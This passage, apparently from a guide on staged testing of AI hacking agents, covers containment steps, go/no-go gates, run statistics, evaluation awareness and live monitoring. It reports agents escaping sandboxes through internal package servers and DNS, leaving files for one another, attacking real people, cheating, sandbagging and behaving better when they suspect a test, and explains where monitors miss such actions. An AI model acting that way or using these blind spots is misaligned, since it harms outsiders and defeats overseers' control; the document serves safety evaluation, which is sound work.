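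In step 4, the agent faces a simulated company network with no outside connection. It has to combine its skills, for example by breaking into one machine, finding a password there and using it on the next. Evaluators also learn whether the agent keeps to the task. They should expect that it sometimes won't, since AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

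A larger practice network also has more ways out, because each machine and shared service brings its own flaws. A Japanese news report explains how this contributed to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Step 5 extends the runs from one hour to 48 hours. An agent that needs a day to recover from a mistake would look incapable in a short test. But a longer run also gives it time to pursue a harmful plan. The most active agent in AISI's July test spent 34 hours on its main attempt, so a one-hour run could not have shown everything it would do.

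Step 6 runs 20 agents at once, each isolated from the others, so evaluators can learn how reliably the model succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 5% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed. The same arithmetic applies to harm. If an agent takes an out-of-scope action in 1% of runs, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 will do so. Running the agents one after another would give the same odds, but evaluators could stop after the first bad run.

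The barriers between agents can also fail. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's agents communicated by leaving files for one another in Artifactory, a software repository.

In step 7, the agent can reach three approved internet addresses, such as a software library and two collections of technical documents. Evaluators learn how much up-to-date tools and information help. This is the first step that connects the agent to outsiders, so the site owners must agree beforehand to take part.

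An agent can still do harm through an approved site. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, one of the first sites a planner would think of approving. Evaluators should therefore allow downloads, block uploads, and check that the agent can't use the connection to reach other systems. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. Stored copies of the three sites would be safer if they served the purpose.

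The sequence has no step with open internet access, however well the agent behaved in step 7, because that would meet an exclusion criterion.

### Changing one setting at a time

Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. If evaluators remove the filters and lengthen the runs on the same day, and an agent then attacks something, they don't know which change to reverse. Making the changes separately also limits how much new danger evaluators introduce at once.

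This rule's weakness is that some harm occurs only when several settings are combined. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts an out-of-scope attack in 1% of runs if it can solve the task, and in 20% if it can't. A filter blocks 95% of these attempts. Evaluators start with a solvable task, the filter on and no internet access.

| Set-up | Runs with an attempt | Runs with an attempt that passes the filter | Runs that affect an outsider |
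|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Filter off | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Unsolvable task | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Internet access | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| All three changes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

No single change affects an outsider in more than one run in 2,000. Together, the three changes do so in one run in five.

AISI's July test combined the same three conditions. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that live internet access and disabled classifiers made the test unusual. AISI chose both, but it did not intend the third condition, a misconfigured prompt that led some agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable. A planner should therefore add whether the task is solvable to the list of settings, and have someone complete the task by the intended route before the first run.

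Evaluators can't test every combination of settings. Eight settings with only two levels each give 256 combinations, including 28 that raise just two settings. Evaluators can instead look for combinations in which one setting gives the agent a reason to leave the task and another removes something that would have stopped it, such as an unsolvable task and a missing filter.

Each dangerous combination then gets its own step, with the network closed. After step 4, evaluators could secretly remove the flag from the practice network and watch what the agent does when it can't win. After step 5, they could run the same test for 48 hours. In the invented example, they would see attempted attacks in 20% of runs before any outsider was at risk, if they counted attempts as well as damage. Twenty agents with access to approved addresses would also need a separate step, because step 6 tests only the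 number of agents and step 7 tests only the addresses.

If the combination includes the open internet, evaluators can simulate the internet as well. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra, and AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers for the test. The model created fake identities and used them to deceive simulated developers, but none of its actions took place in the real world. A model that behaves well in such a test may do so because it has recognised the simulation.

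### How far apart the steps should be

Small steps slow down an evaluation, but large ones can take evaluators past the point where their precautions work. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a mathematical model that helps evaluators choose a step size. The model is designed to show how well tests track the danger of AI systems as the systems improve.

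Bova and colleagues rank all tests on a single scale by the severity of the danger each can detect. An AI system has a true danger level, y, which evaluators can't see. The system fails every test above that level. Tests at or below it may reveal the capability or miss it, depending on how sensitive they are. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detected a dangerous capability. Bova and colleagues assume tests never give false alarms, so this estimate is a lower bound on y.

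They write the sensitivity of the tests at level u as r(u). The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x is then:

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from x to y

If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by at least d is e^(−kd). The average shortfall is about 1/k, which is half a level when k = 2 and two levels when k = 0.5.

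Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. AI systems rise one level in each period. With the more sensitive tests, evaluators take half a period on average to notice that a system has crossed the threshold. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take one and a half periods and have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

Evaluators may lack the resources to build tests for the most severe dangers. When Bova and colleagues sharply reduce test sensitivity above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing of the danger threshold is about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. When they also move the threshold past the point where good testing ends, that chance exceeds 80% with either set of tests. Evaluators therefore need good tests above the danger threshold as well as below it.

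The same formula can help space the steps. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, a system 3/k levels above its best result would have only about a 5% chance of doing so badly. A cautious evaluator would therefore choose containment that can hold a system 3/k levels above that result.

Suppose the containment planned for the next step is adequate up to level 6, and the agent's best result so far is level 4. With k = 2, the margin is 1.5 levels. The agent is unlikely to be above level 5.5, so evaluators can go ahead. With k = 0.5, the margin is six levels. The agent could be as high as level 10, so evaluators should improve the tests or the containment before taking the step.

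A range of levels with no tests adds its full width to the margin. If evaluators have no tests between levels 4 and 6, the margin with k = 2 rises from 1.5 levels to 3.5, and they should no longer go ahead. This is a reason to add steps between the small programs of step 3 and the whole simulated company of step 4, such as a network of two machines and then a network of five.

These numbers are less precise than they look because evaluators rarely know how sensitive their tests are, and Bova and colleagues accept that this is usually hard to measure. Sensitivity may also fall at the most dangerous levels, where an AI system may have a reason to underperform. Placing capabilities on a single line is another large simplification, since an agent may be excellent at exploiting software and poor at deceiving people. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one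 context will carry over to another.

Bova and colleagues also ignore any harm from the tests. They recommend dividing resources between tests near the system's current estimated level and more severe ones. That is good advice for building tests, but evaluators running a graded sequence can't jump to a severe test just because it would be informative. They can prepare it in advance and run it when earlier results justify the risk.

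### When the model changes

Testing a more capable model under an old protocol is a new step, even if every other setting is the same. AISI's open internet access, for example, had seemed acceptable with earlier models. Business Standard reports that AISI had never seen an agent target real people before one did so in July. Protocols can also become outdated quickly. AISI says that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased.

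A newer model can be more or less dangerous than its predecessor. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5 used motivated reasoning more often than less capable Anthropic models. But in Anthropic's simulated challenge, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. Evaluators therefore can't predict a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's.

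A sensible rule is to start every new model at the first step. The rehearsal then uses the previous model, whose abilities evaluators have now measured, in place of the older one. The early steps are short, so repeating them takes little time compared with the later ones. A new scaffold can also justify a return to the start, since Project Naptime's scaffold greatly improved an unchanged model's results. For a smaller change, such as one extra tool, evaluators can go back to the first step that the change affects.

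The rule is harder to apply during training, when a model changes continually and a developer may save hundreds of checkpoints. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Developers would then have to decide again whether to continue training, though this requirement doesn't settle how often they should do so.

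Evaluators can also tie the restart to a capability threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring rule that covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

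In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's Critical level. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. The company said such a model requires stronger safeguards.

Thresholds save a lot of repeated testing, but evaluators learn that a model has crossed one only when a test detects it. Bova and colleagues' calculations show that this may be some time later. Testing regular checkpoints shortens the delay, and evaluators can allow for it by restarting the sequence somewhat below the threshold.

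### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies a similar order to a model's whole development, much as regulators let genetically modified organisms out of the laboratory in stages. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to other people and organisations. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model.

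In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to get online, escape the sandbox or contact agents in other sandboxes.

Internal deployment gives a model much more access. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, it tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour, partly by replaying recorded sessions of its coding assistant, Codex. It also applies the same classifiers against cyber attacks and biological weapons as in the public version. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before broader internal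 deployment.

These precautions don't remove the problem of changing several settings at once. If a model misbehaves after the move, OpenAI may find it hard to tell which kind of access led to it. It could divide the stage, for example by first giving a few employees a version that can read source code but not change it.

External deployment brings in many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI runs further safety evaluations before release and has third parties test its most capable models. After release, it looks for misuse across accounts.

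Some settings are highest in the research stage. A research model may not have finished its safety training, and OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. The Hugging Face incident also happened in this stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it was mainly caused by an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A developer that reserved its strictest controls for models close to release would have applied them too late.

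## Go and no-go decisions between steps

A team may have spent weeks on a test by the time it reaches a gate, and ambiguous results start to look like good ones. For example, if an agent scanned an address outside the practice network, the first person to read the log may call it a warning sign, but by the end of the meeting everyone may have agreed that the agent was only exploring.

### What a gate needs

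Evaluators can guard against this by writing down the criteria before they see any results. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend this for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. They want experts to settle each threshold while designing the test, because disagreement then does far less damage than disagreement over the final results. A threshold should also be easy to measure, closely related to the feared harm, and clear enough that experts will agree whether a model has crossed it.

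Go and no-go decisions need criteria that can be checked against the logs. "The agent behaved responsibly" is a poor criterion because two people can read the same log and disagree about whether it was met. "In 30 runs, the agent sent nothing to any address outside the practice network" is better because it leaves much less room for disagreement.

Gekker and colleagues also advise evaluators to specify the decision before they design the test. At a gate the decision is narrow, such as whether this model may run in this sandbox for 48 hours instead of one. Evaluators can't make that decision from a high score on the tasks, which if anything suggests that the next step is riskier.

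The evidence has to cover both the model's conduct and the containment, because either can fail while the other looks fine. Evaluators can't learn whether the sandbox has a way out from an agent that never looks for one. Prolonged attempts to break out are a failure of conduct even if the sandbox holds.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish two arguments that a system is safe from misuse. The first is that it lacks the ability to cause harm. The second is that a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, has tried hard to defeat the safeguards and failed. In a graded test, the first argument weakens as the model keeps succeeding, so by the later gates evaluators have to rely mostly on the second. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the red team from the people who built the defences, so that they don't share blind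 spots, and giving it advantages such as full knowledge of those defences.

The criteria should also cover near misses. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on incidents in the training and testing of highly capable AI, which they call "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Their definition of an incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, and an agent that obeys a malicious message planted on a web page counts as instructed. That may be sensible for reporting, but a go or no-go decision should count both instructed and uninstructed actions, because the containment let the action through either way.

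If evidence is missing, the decision should be not to proceed. AISI adopted this default for internet access after its July incident, requiring staff to justify access rather than grant it by default. Evidence can also be missing after the runs have taken place. In their replication of that incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra's results because the model recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. When deciding whether to move to the next step, evaluators should treat such a result as missing evidence, however well the model behaved.

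The written gate can be short. In an invented example, a team that wants to move from one-hour runs to 48-hour runs might write:

- Go only if a person has read the transcripts of all 30 one-hour runs and found no attempt to act outside the practice network.
- Go only if a red team has spent three days trying to leave the current sandbox, and failed.
- Go only if a test alarm at 3 a.m. reached the person on call within five minutes, and that person ended a run.
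- In any other case, including a missing log, don't go.
- The head of security decides, or her deputy if she is away.

### Checks before each run

Approval at a gate covers a whole step, but someone can change a firewall rule or a prompt between runs. Evaluators therefore also need a short check before every run.

| Check | How to make it | An incident it might have prevented or shortened |
|---|---|---|
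| The network is closed | Try to reach outside addresses from the agent's own machine, by every route, including website lookups and software servers | Anthropic's tests with Irregular, where neither company knew about the connection |
| The monitor is on | Carry out a harmless forbidden action and time how long it takes to reach someone who can end the run | AISI's test, where detection took up to three days |
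| The task is solvable as intended | Have a person complete it from the exact prompt the agent will get | AISI's test, where a misconfigured prompt misled some agents |
| Every name is fictional | Look up each company, website and project name again | The break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 at a company that shared its name with a fictional target |
| The prompt is true and states the scope | Compare each claim in the prompt with the actual set-up | Anthropic's tests, where the prompt said there was no internet access |

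Evaluators need to check the names again because the first check can be wrong or go out of date. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to "human oversight". The company had believed the name matched no real entity when it designed the evaluation. Even a name that is unused when evaluators design a test may belong to a real business by the time they run it.

AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. These checks are worthwhile even for evaluators who care only about accurate scores, because failure on an impossible task gives no evidence about an agent's ability.

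The US agencies advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should use AI for this only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. Whoever built the environment should not make the pre-run check, and where two companies share the work, they need to agree in writing which of them checks the network.

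### What a clean step proves

Suppose the agent does nothing wrong in any run of a step. Let p be the true chance of an out-of-scope action in a single run. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | The true rate could still be as high as |
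|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 30 or more runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The first row applies to a cancer researcher who uses the 3+3 rule and sees no serious side effects in the first three patients.

The 9.5% bound after 30 clean runs is a worst case rather than a best guess. If the true rate were that high, there would be an 86% chance of at least one event in the next 20 runs at the same settings. The chance would be 39% for someone who began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Even a 39% chance is uncomfortable if an event means an attack on a stranger.

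The rates seen in 2026 show what pilot runs can and can't catch.

| Evaluation | Rate | Chance that ten pilot runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 at AISI | 9 in 43 runs | 10% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 1 in 35 runs | 75% | 104 |
| Claude models at Anthropic | 3 in 141,000 runs | 99.98% | About 141,000 |

Ten pilot runs would therefore have been worthwhile for Mythos 5, provided somebody read the transcripts before starting the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have passed. The last row uses the count from The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), three cases in more than 141,000 runs, and no pilot of a practical size would have revealed a problem that rare. Those three cases involved six runs, so counting runs instead of cases would halve the number of pilot runs needed to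 about 70,000. The count also pools different models and tasks, some of which were surely riskier than others.

A step can also appear clean because reviewers missed bad runs in its logs. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, for example, missed a fourth case. If reviewers notice 80% of bad runs, evaluators have to divide the upper bound on the bad-run rate by 0.8, so 30 apparently clean runs are consistent with a true rate as high as 12%.

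A related mistake is to stop testing for a rare harm once the observed rate stops changing. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends an evaluation when its estimates are precise or stable enough. That saves computing power when evaluators measure how often a model solves a task. But if ten runs testing for a rare harm are all clean, the observed rate stays at 0% and looks stable, even though the upper bound on the true rate is still 26% after the tenth run.

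All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning that none affects another. AISI's agents broke this assumption when they left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents used. If 300 agents run in 30 groups of ten, and anything one agent discovers reaches the rest of its group, in the worst case each group amounts to a single run. A clean record then gives an upper bound of 9.5% per group instead of 1% per agent, and when a group goes wrong, ten agents may attack at once.

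The results of separate runs can also share a cause even when the agents have no contact. Thirty runs on one well-built task provide little evidence about a task with a faulty prompt. Varying the task helps. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 different simulated hacking challenges to measure how often eight recent models would attack people unconnected with the task. This gives a broader picture than 100 attempts at one challenge.

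A team that can do only 30 runs can show that misconduct isn't common, but not that it's rare, so it also has to make sure that the containment would make an attempt harmless.

### Why good conduct may not carry over

The upper bound applies to more runs at the same settings, but passing a gate changes them. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think developers can test safety measures step by step because AI progress shows "approximate continuity". They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This is a reasonable basis for comparing one model with its successor, but a weaker one for deciding whether to pass a gate, because connecting a machine to the internet is not a gradual change, and a model can behave differently without becoming more able.

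A model might pass a step because it recognises that it is being tested. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the July situation in simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, while the other six models frequently did. At a go/no-go decision, this result would look like an easy pass. But after reading the transcripts, the researchers think Opus 5.5 may have improved on earlier Anthropic models partly because it remarks more often that someone might be testing its alignment. Models that suspect this generally don't attack, and Anthropic's more recent models suspect it more.

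Mythos 5, by contrast, justified attacking the targets by claiming they were simulated. So a model that thinks it is in an artificial setting may behave better than it would in reality because it believes somebody is judging it, or it may behave worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. Evaluators should record which of these beliefs appears in the transcripts.

More runs don't solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. In a hypothetical example, a model recognises the test in 95% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but attacks in one in five of the rest. Its overall attack rate is 1%, so there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will show no attacks. If the next step is realistic enough that the model never recognises it as a test, the rate rises to 20%. On average, only one or two of the 30 earlier runs provided any evidence about that step. Evaluators would need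 about 600 runs to collect 30 in which the model didn't recognise the test, and they could identify those 30 only if the model always wrote down its suspicions.

If evaluators ask a model whether an attack would be harmful, a good answer shouldn't count towards a go decision, because the model may still attack. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary to show that the target was real. After about four edits on average, the model usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

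An explicit order worked better than the facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 samples. But if an instruction fails 12% of the time, a ten-run pilot still has a 28% chance of showing no failures.

Reviewers also have to read what the agent did, not just what it wrote about its intentions. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so a search for such reasoning would have missed many of the attacks, and for some models most of them.

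A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hides its hacking ability on the small tasks, evaluators may approve a sandbox that is too weak to contain it. A margin for ordinary test error doesn't cover this, because it only allows for abilities that the tests miss by accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI put sandbagging among the risks that are poorly understood or lack adequate tests.

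Evaluators can check whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, by looking for odd patterns such as failing easy tasks while solving harder ones, or scoring well below its predecessor. They can also train the model briefly on the task and see whether its score rises sharply. A model that passes these checks may still be sandbagging, so evaluators shouldn't weaken containment because of a low score.

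### Who decides

The evaluation team knows the most about the test and can decide quickly whether to continue. But it also wants to finish, and it may have built the sandbox it is judging. Any member of the team should be able to halt a step, but starting the next one should require agreement from someone outside the team.

The US guidance leaves the decision to start or resume a run to senior leadership, which should approve it only if satisfied with the level of risk. Senior leaders can accept a costly delay that a junior evaluator would struggle to impose, and they can't later claim they weren't told about the risk. But they are usually responsible for the release date too, and they can be satisfied too easily if there are no written criteria for judging the results.

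The guidance also allows one risk assessment to cover several runs. This is practical because no executive will read 122 separate assessments, but an assessment can stay in use after its assumptions stop being true, as AISI's old judgment about open internet access did. If each assessment covered only one model and one step, it would expire when either changed.

A company can also refer the question to an internal safety group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The group is less involved in the test than the evaluators are, but it can only advise. A developer could give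 such a group a binding veto over the steps of a dangerous test and still leave release decisions to its executives.

An outside board, like the independent boards that monitor large medical trials, has the least stake in the launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that third-party assessors give additional protection against "self-confirmation". The US agencies want external auditors to examine an organisation's controls and monitoring. In both cases the outsiders provide evidence but don't make the decision. A board with the authority to decide would be slower, depend on the developer for information, and let more people know about dangerous results.

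An outside board and a named person inside the company can share these decisions. The board could approve the sequence of steps and its criteria in advance, then decide in person only at gates where the next step might affect a third party. The named person, who reports to neither the head of evaluations nor the head of the product, could decide the rest. If she says no, an executive who disagrees should have to convince the board.

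### Pressure to hurry

A no-go decision can delay a product worth billions of dollars. The Space Lab raises this problem with the US government's voluntary hacking tests, which depend on companies cooperating even when the findings might delay a launch or require expensive fixes. Shah and colleagues worry about a "race to the bottom on safety" if developers compete without shared standards.

Outside testers also have fewer resources. Gold (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when the three companies agreed to give it models before launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

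Short testing periods limit what a clean step can prove. With 48-hour runs, completing 300 runs would take 600 days on one machine or 30 days on twenty. If the launch is two weeks away, the twenty machines can complete 140 runs, provided nobody spends a day reading the first transcript before starting the others. A clean record would then leave an upper bound of 2.1%. A team under pressure will be inclined to skip the sentinel run and start all twenty agents at once, so up to twenty could be misbehaving before anyone has read a log.

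The developer can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance what happens if the test isn't finished in time. For instance, it could promise to treat the model as having the dangerous capability and release it only with the safeguards that capability requires. If those safeguards are ready, the launch can then go ahead on the planned date without anyone having to treat an unfinished test as passed.

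People who want to move faster are right, though, that delay has drawbacks. Until the test is done, nobody knows how dangerous the model is, yet the developer's staff may already be using it every day and thieves may be trying to copy it. Hospitals and banks also have to wait for a model that could help them find weaknesses in their systems. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations hold back useful models and can erode the trust evaluators need when a real danger appears.

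The cost of waiting depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. The hypothetical developer choosing between an open release and vetted customers would lose $10 million by restricting a harmless agent. If that loss builds up evenly over a year, a two-week delay costs about $0.4 million. If evaluators used the two weeks to halve the 0.5% chance that a live test would publish a hospital group's records, they would save $2.5 million in expected damage. This comparison assumes that the agent stays restricted while they work. If a thousand employees keep using it with full internet access, the delay makes the test safer but leaves everyone else exposed for two more weeks.

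## Monitoring and stopping rules during a run

After a go decision, an agent may work for 48 hours before anyone meets to discuss it again. During that time, evaluators have to notice a harmful action soon enough to limit the damage, and they need to agree beforehand how to respond. Companies that hire hackers to test their security already expect this. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes the usual terms, which list the targets and excluded systems, set conditions for stopping, and require the hackers to notify the client if they find live data.

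### What to watch

The most direct evidence is the record of the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it opens and the messages it sends. People can't read this record fast enough on their own. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July's break-in, or roughly three a minute for four days. Evaluators therefore use software, often another AI model, to check the actions as they happen.

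In a hacking test, almost everything the agent does looks like an attack. A monitor can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones only if evaluators have given it the scope of the exercise. It may also miss a command that looks routine but has an effect nobody foresaw.

Network traffic shows which outside systems the agent contacts, regardless of what the agent believes about them. In an offline test, a rule based on traffic is simple because any outside connection is a reason for alarm. The rule is harder to write when evaluators approve some addresses, since a permitted site can still receive something harmful. Traffic records also don't show harm that stays inside the sandbox, such as a working attack program left in a log.

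Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it may give a warning before any harm occurs. OpenAI points out, for example, that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. But many of the attacks in AISI's simulations came without any explicit reasoning about harm. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise models for their written reasoning during training, because this may teach them to hide what they are really thinking, but it found that some of its training runs had done so accidentally. Evaluators should therefore raise an alarm when the reasoning looks suspicious, but never cancel one because the reasoning looks harmless.

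Decoys, also called canaries, are files, passwords or machines that nobody has a reason to touch. The American agencies' October guidance recommends them for detecting agents that have gone beyond their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. For example, evaluators might put a file called "staff passwords" on a machine outside the practice network. An agent that opens it has almost certainly left its task, so false alarms are rare. The same file would be useless as a decoy inside the practice network, where the agent is supposed to look for passwords. An untouched decoy proves little, since the agent may have gone somewhere else.

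The agent can also report a problem itself. One of Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, so evaluators should give every agent a command that ends the run and alerts a person. The command takes almost no work to add, but it doesn't help when the agent doesn't identify its own actions as a problem.

Evaluators need to use several of these signals at once and retest them on each new model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. An unchanged monitor that worked well last year may therefore miss more this year.

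### The monitors that Anthropic and AISI introduced

Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. Sampling is poorly suited to rare problems, though it works for common ones. A review of one transcript in ten will miss a single bad run nine times out of ten.

In August Anthropic introduced a classifier that monitors the agent during a run for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape from it, and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, which is a request the agent sends to other software, it blocks the call before the software can act on it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading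 it.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be given the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. An agent can go out of scope without leaving the sandbox, for example by attacking a forbidden machine.

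AISI's July alert came from general network security. AISI responded with monitoring designed to watch each evaluation as it runs, which can flag or block out-of-scope actions. A block prevents that action immediately, while a flag lets the agent continue until somebody responds.

A model needs live monitoring even if its alignment was tested before release. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Its pre-release tests now include a hacking challenge that has no permitted solution. The Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxes alone, so it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

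### What a delay costs

After AISI's incident, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

Suppose agents take one severe action per 100 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. With 40 agents running at once, evaluators should expect 0.4 severe actions an hour. The expected number of further actions before anyone stops the agents is:

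Number of agents × actions per agent-hour × hours of delay

With a 24-hour delay, this comes to 40 × 0.01 × 24, or 9.6 severe actions. With a five-minute delay it is about 0.03.

| Delay before the stop | 1 agent | 40 agents | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.24 | 9.6 | 288 |
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 0.0008 | 0.03 | 1 |

The delay has to include the time to detect, decide and act. AISI took up to three days to detect its agents' actions and about an hour to stop them, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster response.

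Evaluators can also use the formula to set a limit on the delay. To keep the expected number of further severe actions to 0.1 or less, the delay can be at most 15 minutes with 40 agents, but only 30 seconds with 1,200. Nobody can reliably read an alert, understand it and respond in 30 seconds, so a test that large needs an automatic stop.

Even an imperfect automatic monitor can limit the damage considerably if its first catch halts all the agents. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of severe actions. If it only blocks the actions it catches, about one of the 9.6 attempted each day will get through. If the first catch halts all the agents, the expected number that get through beforehand is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11 in total. Under the same rule, a monitor that catches half would let through one on average. This calculation assumes that misses are random. If the monitor always misses a certain type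 of action, actions of that type will never trigger the halt, and evaluators will need another signal to detect them.

### Four levels of stop

The mildest response is to block the action and let the run continue. This is enough for a small mistake, such as trying to open a practice machine that is off limits. But the agent can look for another route, so repeated blocks should end the run.

Ending a run stops one agent. Evaluators should do this when they no longer trust what the agent will do next but have no reason to think other runs share the problem.

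Halting a step stops every run with the same set-up and prevents new ones from starting. If one of 40 agents gets out of its sandbox, the other 39 may get out the same way, because they are working in copies of that sandbox.

Pausing the programme also stops dangerous tests in other steps and projects. This makes sense when the failure involves something they share, such as a network, a monitor or a contractor. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models for what CNA reported as "several weeks". OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and, it says, expanded its monitoring.

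A developer can also pause before any outsider is affected. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

The table gives possible triggers for an offline cyber test. The time limits are illustrative.

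| Severity | Trigger | Immediate stop | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent tries to use a practice machine that is off limits | Block the action | End the run at a second attempt, and count the run towards the step's limit |
| Serious | The agent tries to contact an outside address, and the sandbox prevents it | End the run | Halt the step until someone has read the transcript |
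| Serious | The agent opens a decoy outside the practice network | End the run | Halt the step and find out how the agent got there |
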